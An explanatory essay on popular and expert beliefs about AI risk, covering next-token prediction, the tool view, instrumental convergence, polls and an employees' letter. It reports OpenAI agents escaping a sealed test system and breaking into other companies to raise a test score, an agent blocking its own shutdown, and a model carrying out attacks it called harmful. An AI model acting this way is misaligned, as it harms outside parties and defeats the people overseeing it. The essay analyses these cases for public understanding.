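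According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own agents had escaped from a sealed test system onto the internet and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents did this to get a better score on a cybersecurity skills test. Someone who knew only that the agents' models generated text one token at a time could not have concluded that the two companies were safe.

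Two narrower versions of the argument are better. One is that a model without tools, whose output goes only to someone who checks it, can do harm only through what that person does. That's correct, and it's a good reason to limit what a model can reach. But the safety comes from the limits and the checking, and it would disappear if a product team gave the model an email account. The same model can therefore pose little danger in one product and a lot in another, so next-token prediction alone can't determine how dangerous it is.

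Another objection to safety arguments is that predicting text doesn't give a system goals. That is a fair point about pretraining, but developers later also reward models for results, such as code that passes tests. A model that has learned to do whatever scores well may take steps that nobody wanted. Whether such a model has a goal is debatable, but its actions can cause harm either way, as in the break-in at Hugging Face.

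The incident is only partial evidence for instrumental convergence. The agents took a harmful step that helped with their assigned task, as the theory predicts, but Axios doesn't report that they tried to preserve themselves or to gain control for its own sake. The incident also complicates the belief that we can always turn AIs off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training, so the people in charge could still intervene, but by then the agents had already broken in. An off switch limits damage only after someone notices a problem, and people may not notice, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands put in front of them.

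### From human-like talk to human-like motives

The opposite mistake is to take a model's statements about itself at face value. For example, a user whose chatbot says it's afraid of being shut down may conclude that it has a survival instinct and will resist shutdown. One respondent to Field's survey said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies".

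Shevlin argued that a model trained on human writing would talk this way whether or not it had feelings or intentions, so such talk is poor evidence of either. The same reasoning applies when a chatbot says it would never hurt anyone, since its training also makes such text likely, though people may find this harder to remember. In tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, a model often made attacks that it described as harmful when asked, so what a model says about harm may not match what it does.

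A model's remark about not wanting to be switched off could be a useful warning even if it isn't a report of a wish, because a model that has learned from stories about machines resisting shutdown might produce the actions in those stories as well as the words if someone gave it the tools. The sensible response is to test repeatedly what the system does when an operator tries to switch it off.

The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't rely on human-like motives. The agent in the example blocked its shutdown because doing so gave it a better chance of success. But the phrase "self-preservation drives", which Field used in the survey, sounds biological, and a researcher who rejects it may only be rejecting the idea, familiar from films, that an AI would have a human-like survival instinct. Field's data weakly suggest that most experts separate the question of whether AIs have minds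 from the question of whether they are dangerous. Agreement that some AIs may have a welfare we should care about had little correlation with the other beliefs, so people who took AI minds seriously were not especially likely to fear AI.

### The case for treating AI as a tool

The best-known defence of the tool view is the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label doesn't mean AI is unimportant. They treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this won't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. O'Donovan and colleagues borrow the phrase to describe their respondents, who worried mainly about how people would use AI and seldom about superintelligence.

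The tool view does not depend on the autocomplete belief. Its supporters can accept that models plan rhymes, prove theorems and break into companies. They can point out that dangerous technologies have usually become safer through ordinary measures, such as inspections, liability and better defaults, and that such measures have also protected people best from language models so far. Separate databases protected Replit's later users, and David C's advice to restrict a system's privileges is standard security practice. The tool view also keeps attention on the people who choose what to deploy. One of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents was not worried about a "super intelligent gone-rogue AI" but was worried about people deploying much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit.

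The weak point is the word "tool", which can mean that people are responsible for AI, which is a good principle, or that AI does only what people direct it to do, which was false of OpenAI's agents. Supporters can reply that this was an accident with a powerful machine and calls for better containment, as it would in a chemical plant. Opponents will say that chemicals don't look for a way out, and that AI gets harder to contain as it gets better at finding weaknesses.

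The researchers disagree about whether ordinary engineering and supervision can keep up as systems become more capable, the question studied in scalable oversight research. A correct account of next-token prediction doesn't answer it, because the same account applies to a model that can barely write a sentence and to one that can break into a company's network. Evidence about how often containment and supervision fail, and whether they fail more often with stronger models, would be far more useful.

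### Public concern and the employees' letter

Many people worry about AI without having an accurate picture of it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A year earlier, 45% told Searchlight that AI looks up its answers in a database. If both figures held at the same time, at least 18% of adults would believe AI looks up its answers and also worry that it could threaten human survival.

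A person who thinks of AI as a huge database may still worry about who will use it and for what. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. Quinnipiac University Poll says its survey followed warnings about rogue AI agents, so news coverage may account for much of the concern. The poll's published results don't include a question on how AI works, so they can't show whether people who understand it better are more or less afraid.

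People can know in detail how language models work and still be seriously concerned about AI. Employees of AI companies presumably understand the models better than most people do. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI capabilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, who almost certainly know that language models predict tokens.

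The letter doesn't show that such knowledge causes concern. People chose whether to sign, and some who didn't may know just as much. Colleagues, employers and public events could also have influenced their decision. In their comments, signatories write mostly about the speed of progress. Stephanie Chan, for example, says that over a decade in AI she has been surprised "again and again" by how fast it advances. A person could reach that view by watching what models do from year to year, without understanding much about how they work.
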